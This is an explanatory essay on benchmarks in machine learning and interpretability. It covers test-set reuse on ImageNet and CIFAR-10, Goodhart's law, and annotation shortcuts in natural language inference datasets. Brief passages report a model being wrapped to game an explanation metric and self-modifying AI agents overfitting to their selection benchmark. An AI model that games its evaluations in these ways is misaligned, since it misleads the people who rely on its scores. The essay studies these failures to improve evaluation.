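# How a single dominant benchmark shapes which interpretability methods get developed

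## What a benchmark does for a field, and three ways it can mislead

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. What a network learns is stored in millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Researchers have proposed many methods for making sense of those numbers, and they increasingly use benchmarks to find out which methods work. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks, data and scoring rules for comparing methods. When most of a field uses the same benchmark, its scores also affect which methods people develop next, because a method that scores well is easier to publish and draws other researchers to work on it.

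### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose several groups write programs that identify a bird from a recording of its song. To compare the programs, an organiser collects 5,000 recordings and asks experts to label each one with the species. The organiser gives the groups 4,000 of the recordings to build their programs with and keeps the other 1,000 as the test set, which is used only for scoring. The metric is the rule that turns a program's output into a score. Here it is the share of test recordings that the program identifies correctly, so a program that gets 800 of the 1,000 right scores 80 per cent. A public leaderboard ranks the programs by score.

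People care about the 80 per cent because they expect the program to do about as well on new recordings. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions that together make this inference safe. The test data must be independent of the programs, so no group may use them to build its program. Each test recording must be drawn independently from the same population. The test set must also be large enough. If a program's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its score on 1,000 recordings has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a lead of half a point on the leaderboard could easily be luck.

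### Why explanations are hard to score

Interpretability researchers usually have no expert who can give them the right answer, the way a bird expert can say which bird is singing. Their methods also produce different kinds of output. Some produce a saliency map, a picture marking which parts of an input most affected a network's output. Others work on activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer for a given input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is inactive on most inputs, and researchers hope that each latent matches a recognisable concept. Other researchers look for circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out particular tasks. Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations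 while it runs.

Scoring any of these directly requires ground truth, the known right answer against which to check a method. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) points out that sparse autoencoders have none, because nobody knows the "true features" of a language model. Researchers instead use proxy metrics, which stand in for the quality they cannot measure. One common proxy is how closely the autoencoder's sum matches the original activation. A close match is reassuring, but it does not establish that the latents correspond to concepts the network uses.

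Sometimes the data cannot settle which of two explanations is right. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation network trained on texts in which all the doctors were men and all the men were doctors. A neuron that responds to "doctor" then also responds to "male". If the neuron represents "doctor", the network may be choosing grammatical gender by profession, which would be a bias. If it represents "male", the network is not doing this, but both explanations fit every training example. Something similar has happened with real networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 explanation of the algorithm that small networks had learned for a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team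 found both incomplete.

Researchers can get ground truth by building a network with a mechanism they chose themselves, then testing whether a method finds it. This approach also assumes that a method that works on the artificial network will work on an ordinary one.

### How shared tests came to organise machine learning

Engineers once used benchmarks mainly to choose between computers, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The present role of benchmarks in research grew out of a funding crisis in American speech and translation technology. The linguist Mark Liberman describes this history in *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech recognition work.

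In the 1960s John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, twice persuaded funders that language technology research was wasting their money. A 1966 report by a committee he led ended US government support for machine translation. In a 1969 letter he accused speech recognition researchers of living on glamour and deceit. He called their work "an experience, not an experiment", because they would build an elaborate system, it would fail in some obscure way, and nobody would learn anything definite.

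Jelinek's group at IBM, which began working on speech recognition in 1972, ran alternative algorithms on the same training and test data and compared them with a fixed, automatic metric. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech recognition programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and extended the idea by requiring whole research groups to compete on the same data. This became known as the common task method. For machine translation, the US standards agency NIST prepared hidden test data and acted as referee.

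Many researchers disliked it at first and complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But Liberman credits the method with giving researchers common goals and lowering the barrier to entry, because newcomers received a well-defined task and the data to attempt it. He says it also let DARPA show its funders steady progress during the decades before any product took off, while many small improvements added up to usable speech recognition and translation. His account comes from an obituary, and obituaries tend to be favorable. We also can't know what would have happened without shared tests. But the years after Pierce's letter give his account some support, because most US companies and academics then kept to very limited speech problems or left the field.

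Interpretability researchers make much the same case today. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) justify their benchmark, *MIB*, by noting that researchers often compare new methods with older ones through ad hoc evaluations. Barez and colleagues add that papers tend to show hand-picked examples and leave out simple baselines. A shared test makes both habits harder to keep up. It can also produce unwelcome results. On one of MIB's two tracks, sparse autoencoder latents did no better than the network's raw neurons.

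There is also evidence that benchmark competition can work under poor conditions. Statisticians used to advise locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly every complaint about benchmarks but observes that in image recognition, the ranking of models mostly carried over from one dataset to another, even though their absolute scores did not. The ranking is more useful than the scores for someone deciding which method to build on.

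### Adaptive overfitting, poor validity and lock-in

Adaptive overfitting occurs when researchers choose methods based on earlier scores on the same test set, and scores rise without a matching gain on new data. Suppose a group makes 100 changes to its bird program, none of which helps or hurts, then submits every version and keeps the one with the best score. True accuracy is 80 per cent throughout, but scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the highest of 100 independent scores is on average about two and a half standard deviations above the mean. The group can therefore expect to announce a score of about 83 per cent for a program that still gets 80 per cent on new recordings. (Versions of one program share most of their mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller.) In this case the recordings are fine, and other groups can still try other approaches.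 Freiesleben and Zezulka note that adaptive reuse does not always invalidate a benchmark, but it can weaken the statistical guarantees considerably, so that the organiser needs a larger test set.

Validity is how closely a score tracks the quality people take it to represent. Suppose one enthusiast recorded all the wrens and another all the robins, each with a different microphone. A program could reach 80 per cent by recognising the hum of the microphone. Limiting each group to one submission, so that nobody can tune a program to the test set, would not fix this, and neither would having the groups try a dozen different designs. The program would still score 80 per cent on new recordings from the same enthusiasts, but it might do little better than guessing when used in a wood. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws, rather than of the test itself.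 Here the score accurately measures performance on these enthusiasts' recordings, and it misleads only people who take it as a measure of skill at recognising birds.

Lock-in is the narrowing of research to questions and methods that the established benchmark rewards. It can happen even when every rise in score reflects a real gain and everyone interprets the scores correctly. For example, a birdsong benchmark might use varied recordings and a new test set every year, so that its score accurately tracks how well a program names a single bird. Ornithologists would also like to know how many birds are singing in a dawn chorus, but a program that counts birds earns nothing on this leaderboard, and after a few years nobody is writing one.

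Lock-in is harder to demonstrate than the other two, since research that nobody did leaves no record. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises the best-known argument for it, by Koch and Peterson. Several families of methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning, because its scores rise reliably with more data and computing power. They argue that if only a record score earns a prestigious publication, the safest course is to make small improvements to whatever already works. But the older methods may have been worse, in which case dropping them was progress. The fact that a method faded is not enough to show which explanation is right.

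*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) offers firmer evidence, showing by experiment that the choice of tasks greatly changes which methods rank highest. A different but equally defensible selection of tasks could therefore have led researchers to pursue different methods. More recently, *Position* (2026) urges machine learning researchers to treat ideas, rather than small leaderboard gains, as the main unit of scientific value.

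### Goodhart's law

Critics of benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This familiar wording is a later version of an observation the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

How badly a measure fails once it becomes a target depends on its errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows this with a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measured score, G is the quality we care about and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the effect is weak, and a high score overstates the quality but is still a sign of it. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of G, then among the very highest scores a higher M goes with a lower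 G. The bird program's inflated score of 83 per cent is an example of the mild case.

Goodhart's law covers adaptive overfitting, where competition makes the score diverge from performance on new data. It also covers a loss of validity that *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls extremal Goodhart, where optimisation pushes people outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from interpretability. It studies a metric for methods that highlight the words behind a language model's decision. The metric measures how much deleting those words lowers the model's confidence. Hsia and colleagues wrapped the model in a program that recognised texts with deleted words and reported low confidence on them. This raised one method's score on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without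 changing the model's predictions or the highlighted words on ordinary reviews.

Goodhart's law does not explain a metric that was wrong from the start, because the microphone hum would mislead people even if no one were competing. Nor does it describe lock-in, which can set in around a score that remains accurate. These problems therefore need different remedies. A new test set every year would expose adaptive overfitting, but it would not help with the missing bird counters.

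### Whether interpretability has a dominant benchmark

No benchmark dominates interpretability as a whole. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues state that mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies networks' internal mechanisms, lacks widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation. This is partly because the methods began with different aims. Researchers score sparse autoencoders on reconstruction and sparsity, circuits on how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering on how much behaviour changes, even though all three can be used to steer a model. The survey lists several benchmarks, including MIB, AxBench, RAVEL and SAEBench. *Pando* (2026), which introduces another, also calls evaluation in the field "fragmented".

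In May 2026 Chanin called SAEBench, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, the "de-facto standard" for evaluating them. This is one researcher's description, but it does not conflict with the survey because it concerns only one family of methods. Chanin also explains how such a standard shapes new designs. Designers of sparse autoencoders make small changes, such as a different penalty or activation function, and defend each with proxy scores. Later designers build on whichever variant scored best. The gains accumulate if the scores are reliable. Otherwise, designers put effort into changes that only look better and overlook real improvements.

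Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", and they intended MIB to provide standards for several kinds of method. But SAEBench, AxBench and MIB all date from 2025, so adaptive overfitting and lock-in have had little time to develop, and researchers have had little time to measure them. Image recognition has a much longer record, with researchers competing on the same benchmark for nearly a decade.

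## ImageNet and CIFAR-10: did years of reusing one test set inflate the scores?

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are image recognition benchmarks on which researchers competed for most of the 2010s. CIFAR-10, published in 2009, consists of photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. A model learns from 50,000 of them and then has to classify the other 10,000. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Because the organisers withheld the official test labels, most researchers scored their models on the 50,000 labelled images of the validation set, which became the test set in practice.

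Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a model before the final test. On ImageNet, they often used the same images for both the choice and the final score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, list well-known code that works this way. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular software library, scores the model on the validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. Tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, so if reusing a test set makes its scores unreliable, ImageNet scores should be unreliable by now.

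### How much reuse can inflate a score

The possible damage depends on whether researchers look at earlier scores before they choose the next method. Suppose they do not: someone fixes k methods in advance and scores them all on the same n examples. For any one method, the probability that its score misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), by a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that at least one of the k methods misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting 2k·e^(−2nε²) equal to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives

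ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

With 10,000 test examples and 1,000 methods, this comes to 2.3 percentage points. With a million methods it is only 3.0 points, because the largest error grows like √(log(k)/n), and logarithms grow slowly.

The calculation no longer holds when each method can depend on earlier scores, because it must then cover every method the researcher might have submitted in response to any possible scores. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so over k rounds, a researcher who reacts to every score could have followed any of about (n + 1)^(k−1) paths. The logarithm of that number is roughly k·log(n), so the guaranteed bound on the error grows to about √(k/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

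A simple trick shows that errors of this size can occur. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) credits it to earlier work by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt. Suppose 1,000 programs each answer 10,000 yes/no questions by tossing a coin. Each program's score has a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.5 points. The highest of 1,000 independent scores is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the luckiest program gets about 50 + 3.24 × 0.5 = 51.6 per cent. Picking the best program from a fixed set therefore inflates the score only slightly.

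Now suppose the researcher uses all 1,000 scores, reversing every answer from any program that scored below 50 per cent. A score of 49.7 then becomes 50.3. On average, a score lies √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4 points, from 50 per cent, so after the reversals the programs average 50.4 per cent.

The researcher then takes a majority vote of the 1,000 programs on each question. On average 504 programs are right, with a standard deviation across questions of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 15.8. The majority is right when more than 500 programs are, and 500 is 4/15.8, or about 0.25, standard deviations below the average. A normally distributed number exceeds such a threshold about 60 per cent of the time, so the vote scores about 60 per cent on the test set. On new questions it would score 50 per cent, because every program is still guessing at random.

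When k is well below n, the vote scores about 1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n), so its inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n). With 10,000 coin-tossers, the vote would score about 79 per cent. The researcher needs the earlier scores only once, to decide which coin-tossers to reverse. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the trick resembles the common practice of combining selected models into one.

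### New test sets built by the old recipe

To find out whether anything like this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran the old models on them (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). The creators of CIFAR-10 had taken its images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and matched the proportions in their new set. This matching mattered because the most common keyword in the airplane class was "stealth bomber". One author selected candidate images, as student labellers had done for the original, and another reviewed them. After they removed near-duplicates, the set had 2,000 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was finished,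 so no model could influence the selection.

For ImageNet, the researchers returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr and collected photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the photographs that showed each class, then sampled ten for each of the 1,000 classes.

Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, and a much simpler, older model fell from 85.6 to 73.1. On ImageNet, the best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. Recht and colleagues estimated that the ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

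But the models finished in almost the same order. The best-fitting lines were

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test set went with more than one point on the new one.

### Why Recht and colleagues blame the data

Accuracy can drop between two test sets because of overfitting to the old set, a difference in the kind of images, or chance. With 10,000 new images, chance can shift accuracy by about one percentage point either way. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared early models with later ones. The designers of later models had more old scores to learn from, so adaptive overfitting should have made those models' accuracy drop more, and the slope of new accuracy against old accuracy should have been below 1. It was above 1 on both benchmarks,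 so they concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

Accuracy also depended on how the new photographs were chosen. Each photograph had a selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who picked it as an example of its class. When the new photographs matched the original ones in selection frequency, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower on photographs that at least 70 per cent of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the ten most-picked photographs in each class. All three sets came from the same pool of Flickr images and had correct labels.

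The slope is weaker evidence than it appears, because a harder test set can produce a slope above 1 by itself. Recht and colleagues use a simple model in which each classifier has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a normal distribution. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount on average, classifiers that score near 100 per cent lose fewer points than those in the middle of the range.

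This model gives a more exacting check than the slope does. The increase in difficulty that takes the old CIFAR-10 design from 85.6 to 73.1 per cent would take the best model from 98.4 to 95.5, which is the score it got. The same calculation for ImageNet, starting from AlexNet, predicts 73.7 per cent for the best model, 1.5 points more than it achieved. So on CIFAR-10 the best model shows no sign of extra overfitting, while ImageNet leaves room for a small effect. (A change in the spread of difficulty could also account for the 1.5 points.)

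### What the new test sets cannot exclude

Comparing models cannot reveal inflation that is the same for all of them. If years of reuse had added three points to every score, the ranking would be unchanged and the slope would look much the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this. Ruling out such uniform inflation would probably require images from the original collection that someone had set aside at the start, and they knew of no such set for either benchmark. Kaggle competition organisers do hold back data in this way, and *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) reports that a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of substantial inflation.

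Later work has explained most of the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet test set. Recht and colleagues estimated each selection frequency from only about ten workers, which made the estimates noisy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, illustrate the problem with two piles of coins, one two-headed and the other fair. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time, their record matches that of the two-headed coins even though they are still fair. In the same way, a typical Flickr photograph that ten workers happened to select was probably more ambiguous than its selection frequency suggested. This was less of a problem for the original ImageNet photographs, which had already been filtered once.

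Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers and found average selection frequencies of 85.2 per cent for the old images and 80.7 per cent for the new. Correcting for this difference explained 8.1 points of the average model's 11.7-point drop in accuracy. The remaining 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, could come from other differences in the images or from adaptive overfitting.

The drop on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain, because the new images do not seem to differ in kind from the old ones. The best network that Recht and colleagues trained to tell the two sets apart was right only 53.1 per cent of the time. Adding half of the new images to the training data raised one model's score on the other half from 84.9 to at most 85.4 per cent. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images in both sets and did about equally well on each.

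Another check does count against overfitting. Recht and colleagues moved the original CIFAR-10 test images into the training data, retrained models, and tested them on a portion of the old training images. If researchers had tuned their designs to the quirks of the original 10,000 test images, scores should have fallen, but three models did about as well as before or slightly better. Researchers had worked with the training images for just as long as the test images, but few had used them to compare published methods.

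### Why the worst case did not happen

The vote among coin-tossers works because their errors are independent. Mania and colleagues found that the errors of real image classifiers are far from independent. They compared 66 ImageNet models in all 2,145 possible pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if errors were independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8 per cent of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7 per cent.

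If two models give the same answers, scoring the second one adds no new chance of a lucky result. By the standard calculation, 50,000 images are enough to score about 257,000 models to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, provided the models are fixed in advance and have typical accuracy. Allowing for the measured similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues raise it to 100 million by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent, though they accept that ImageNet models do not quite meet these assumptions.

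An automatic search that chose new model designs for CIFAR-10 based on earlier results also produced very similar models. Pairs of these models agreed on 97.5 per cent of images, compared with the roughly 94 per cent expected if models with the same accuracy made errors independently.

If competition on a benchmark draws researchers towards one family of designs, their models will tend to make the same mistakes, and the test set can be reused more before scores become inflated. This lock-in could therefore protect a field from adaptive overfitting, so the absence of one problem is little evidence that the other is absent. Mania and colleagues leave open why the models are so alike.

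Feldman and colleagues suggest that having many classes makes scores harder to inflate. Learning that an answer is probably wrong gives away the right one on a yes/no question, but leaves 999 possibilities on a question with 1,000 answers. They prove that, for someone who starts with no knowledge of the right labels, the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

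They also tried to overfit to ImageNet on purpose, starting from a model that scored 75.1 per cent and making 5,200 submissions. Using the model's own confidence in each class as a guide, they gained 0.42 points. Concentrating on the 10,000 images the model was least sure about raised the gain to 1.44 points. When they also considered only the model's top two guesses for each of those images, which makes the task close to a yes/no test again, the gain rose to 3.0 points. A researcher trying to build a better classifier would be unlikely to do all this by accident.

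The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 has only ten and Recht and colleagues saw no more adaptive overfitting there than on ImageNet. Arora and Zhang also object that the theorem deals with an unnatural distribution of labels, and that the stronger assumption made by Mania and colleagues is hard to verify. They propose instead to bound the inflation of a single model's score using the length of the model's description.

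At most 2^b descriptions are b bits long, so a model that a researcher can describe in b bits belongs to a list of 2^b models that someone could in principle have written down before the test set existed. The calculation for methods fixed in advance then applies, with 2^b in place of k, and gives an error of at most about √(b/n). This bound holds however many other models people tried.

The description has to make sense to a reader who knows everything that was known when the test set was created and has learned nothing since. This is why the name refers to Rip van Winkle, who slept through years of news. This reader would understand "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum is an older technique. Batch normalisation came later, so the description has to explain it, which adds roughly 100 bits to its length. The technique may have become popular because it raised scores on benchmarks like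 this one.

Arora and Zhang applied the method to ResNet-152, an influential ImageNet model. Its reported error rate was 4.49 per cent, where an error means that the right class was not among its five best guesses. They described the model in 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted and whether the reader knew about AlexNet. This gave an upper bound of 7.4 to 9.5 per cent on its true error rate. Unlike the comparison between old and new test sets, the bound also covers inflation common to every model, but it is loose because the higher figure is about twice the reported error. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that do machine learning research.

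### A direct measurement

All this work estimates the effects of choices that researchers made years earlier and mostly did not record. In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues published an experiment that measured one source of inflation directly. They looked at hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the step size for each update.

In each run, Fregonara and colleagues divided the data afresh into training, validation and test sets and trained 30 versions of a model with randomly drawn hyperparameters. From these 30, they picked the version with the best validation score and the version with the best test score. Because both came from the same pool, the difference between their test scores can only be the gain from tuning on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total. Three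 of the benchmarks, CoLA, MRPC and RTE, are small tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | Test examples per run | Gain, in points (range over eight designs) | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | name the object in a photograph | about 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 48.3% |
| CoLA | judge whether a sentence is grammatical | about 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 20.0% |
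| MRPC | judge whether two sentences mean the same | about 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 12.9% |
| MNIST-1D | classify simplified digit signals | about 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 41.2% |
| RTE | judge whether one text implies another | about 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 25.8% |

The gain from choosing versions on the test set was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, but usually smaller than the variation between runs. Almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs showed no gain, nearly always because the same version won on both the test and validation sets. The advantage disappeared when Fregonara and colleagues tried their CIFAR-10 winners on the 2,000 new images collected by Recht and colleagues. Versions chosen on the test set averaged 86.12 per cent on these images, and those chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16.

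The choice of tuning set hardly changed the rankings. On three benchmarks, the eight designs finished in the same order. On MRPC and CoLA, one neighbouring pair swapped places, but the two designs in each pair were too close to tell apart. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they report it.

That advice works only if everyone follows the same practice. On MRPC, the second-placed design scored 87.13 per cent after tuning on the test set, which would beat the top design's 86.23 per cent without such tuning. A leaderboard that mixed the two practices could therefore rank the wrong design first.

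The experiment also tests only a mild form of reuse. Random search does not learn from earlier scores, so it is much closer to fixing 30 methods in advance than to the coin-tossers' vote. Going from 30 to 100 versions on MNIST-1D made little difference, but that was still one search by one team. In a real field, thousands of teams copy whatever scored well and publish mainly their successes, so the inflation can build up from one paper to the next. Fregonara and colleagues say their design does not capture this.

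### Conditions behind the reassuring result

The evidence from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 comes from large test sets. In the table above, the gain on RTE, which has about 509 test examples, was more than ten times the gain on CIFAR-10. Even a large test set may not prevent overfitting when software chooses which changes to keep, because a program can react to every score indefinitely. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that do well on a benchmark. Several existing selection methods overfitted to the evaluation set, and one still made 71 false promotions with 10,000 examples in the set.

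Both benchmarks also have a simple metric, the share of images that a model classifies correctly. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) examines benchmarks that score each submission on several criteria and let people choose how to weight them. If the number of criteria stays fixed, the test set only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once there are about log(k) criteria, it has to grow with √k, even if the organiser uses the best possible rule for releasing scores. For a million submissions, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. Another common explanation for ImageNet's durability is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous record. The result limits this explanation, because the habit offers good protection when there is one record to beat but much less when every weighting of the criteria has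 its own record.

Finally, people could trust the labels, because a person can usually tell whether a photograph shows a goldfish. Some ImageNet classes have no exact definition, and the trouble with selection frequencies shows that the details of labelling matter a lot. But Recht and colleagues could still collect new photographs, pay people to label them, and use them to check the old scores. Sparse autoencoders have no ground truth, so nobody could check their scores this way.

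## GLUE and SuperGLUE: high scores won by shortcuts

Building a new test set with the original method can reveal whether reuse of the old one has inflated scores, and researchers checked ImageNet this way. But the new test set repeats any fault in the method. Researchers found such a fault in data behind GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a 2018 benchmark of nine English-language tasks. A public leaderboard ranked models by their average score, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* describes how researchers came to treat that score as a general marker of progress in language processing.

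### How crowd workers wrote the examples

Four of GLUE's nine tasks test natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second. The largest, MultiNLI, has about 393,000 training pairs and three possible answers: entailment (the hypothesis must be true), contradiction (it must be false) and neutral (it might be either). MultiNLI extends an earlier dataset called SNLI, which was the standard test of inference for years but is not part of GLUE.

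For SNLI, crowd workers read captions of Flickr photographs and wrote three sentences for each: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". This method cheaply produced hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, but people fall into habits when they write sentences quickly.

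### Answering without the premise

The label describes how two sentences relate, so a program given only the hypothesis should do little better than always giving the most common answer, which scores 34.3 per cent on SNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using little more than single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67.0 per cent on SNLI, and 53.9 and 52.3 per cent on MultiNLI's two test sets, where the most common answer scores about 35 per cent. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently got almost the same results with a neural network, which scored 69.0 per cent on SNLI and about 55 per cent on MultiNLI.

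Certain words in a hypothesis predict its label. Poliak and colleagues found 52 SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody", all of them contradictions. Captions usually describe people doing things, so a worker can easily contradict one by writing that nobody is doing them. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" probably comes from workers contradicting captions about dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers took them from the example in the instructions.

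Doing well without the premise can reflect real knowledge about the world rather than bad data. On one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, the network had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, whereas relying on the word "nobody" requires no such knowledge.

To see whether three leading models relied on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into those their simple classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best model scored 93.4 per cent on the first group of SNLI pairs and 72.7 per cent on the second. The gap probably overstates how much the model relied on the clues, because the second group will include pairs that are hard for other reasons. The model also scored far above chance on the second group, so it was using some information from the premise.

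*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tests three newer models, including BERT, which Google trained on a large body of text before it learned particular tasks. When the researchers removed the premises from MultiNLI, all three scored about 35 per cent, no better than always choosing the most common answer. The test leaves open whether the models use shortcuts when both sentences are present. They had been trained on complete pairs, so the low scores may only show that they fall back on one answer when the premise is missing.

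### HANS: a test built around a suspected shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for a shortcut that uses both sentences, in which a model answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words. In MultiNLI's training data, they found 2,158 pairs that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, so a model that learns it will usually be right.

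HANS, the test set built by McCoy and colleagues, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gives the answer "entailment" for every pair, which is correct for half of them. A model that relies on it should therefore score close to 100 per cent on that half and close to zero on the other, while guessing would score 50 per cent on each. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. BERT scored highest on MultiNLI's own test, with 84 per cent.

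| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is ... | A pair on which it fails | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
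| a complete clause or phrase from the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

None of the other three models scored above 11 per cent in the last column. Some HANS sentences are hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent and linguists 97 per cent. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, so difficulty alone does not explain the models' lopsided scores.

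McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, leaving out the test sentences. BERT now scored 100 per cent on every part of HANS, but its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1 to 84.4. For two of the older models, MultiNLI scores fell by 3.1 and 6.4 points. Anyone competing for the top score on a leaderboard therefore had little reason to fix the fault, since the repair would have looked like a trivial gain for BERT and a loss for those two models.

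Some of the improvement came from learning the templates. On a separate set of comparison sentences, BERT's accuracy on cases where the shortcut fails rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

### Why a fresh test set would not have revealed the fault

If researchers had repeated the ImageNet exercise with new captions, new crowd workers and the old instructions, the workers would probably have written "nobody" and "sleeping" too. Models that had learned these clues would then have scored about as well as before.

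MultiNLI comes close to this experiment. Crowd workers wrote its hypotheses in the same way, but for premises from fiction, letters and telephone conversations, and hypothesis-only classifiers still worked, though less well. Traces of the shortcut remain even in *AmericasNLI* (2021), a dataset in low-resource languages that builds on SNLI and MultiNLI. The best hypothesis-only model averaged 44.2 per cent on it, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among the three answers.

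A classifier can learn the giveaway words from the training data and score higher because of them on its first submission, so reuse of the test set was not the cause either. Like the microphone hum in the birdsong example, these words are a problem of validity. McCoy and colleagues argue that to detect such problems, researchers also need test data that deliberately differs from the training data.

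### Passing the human baselines

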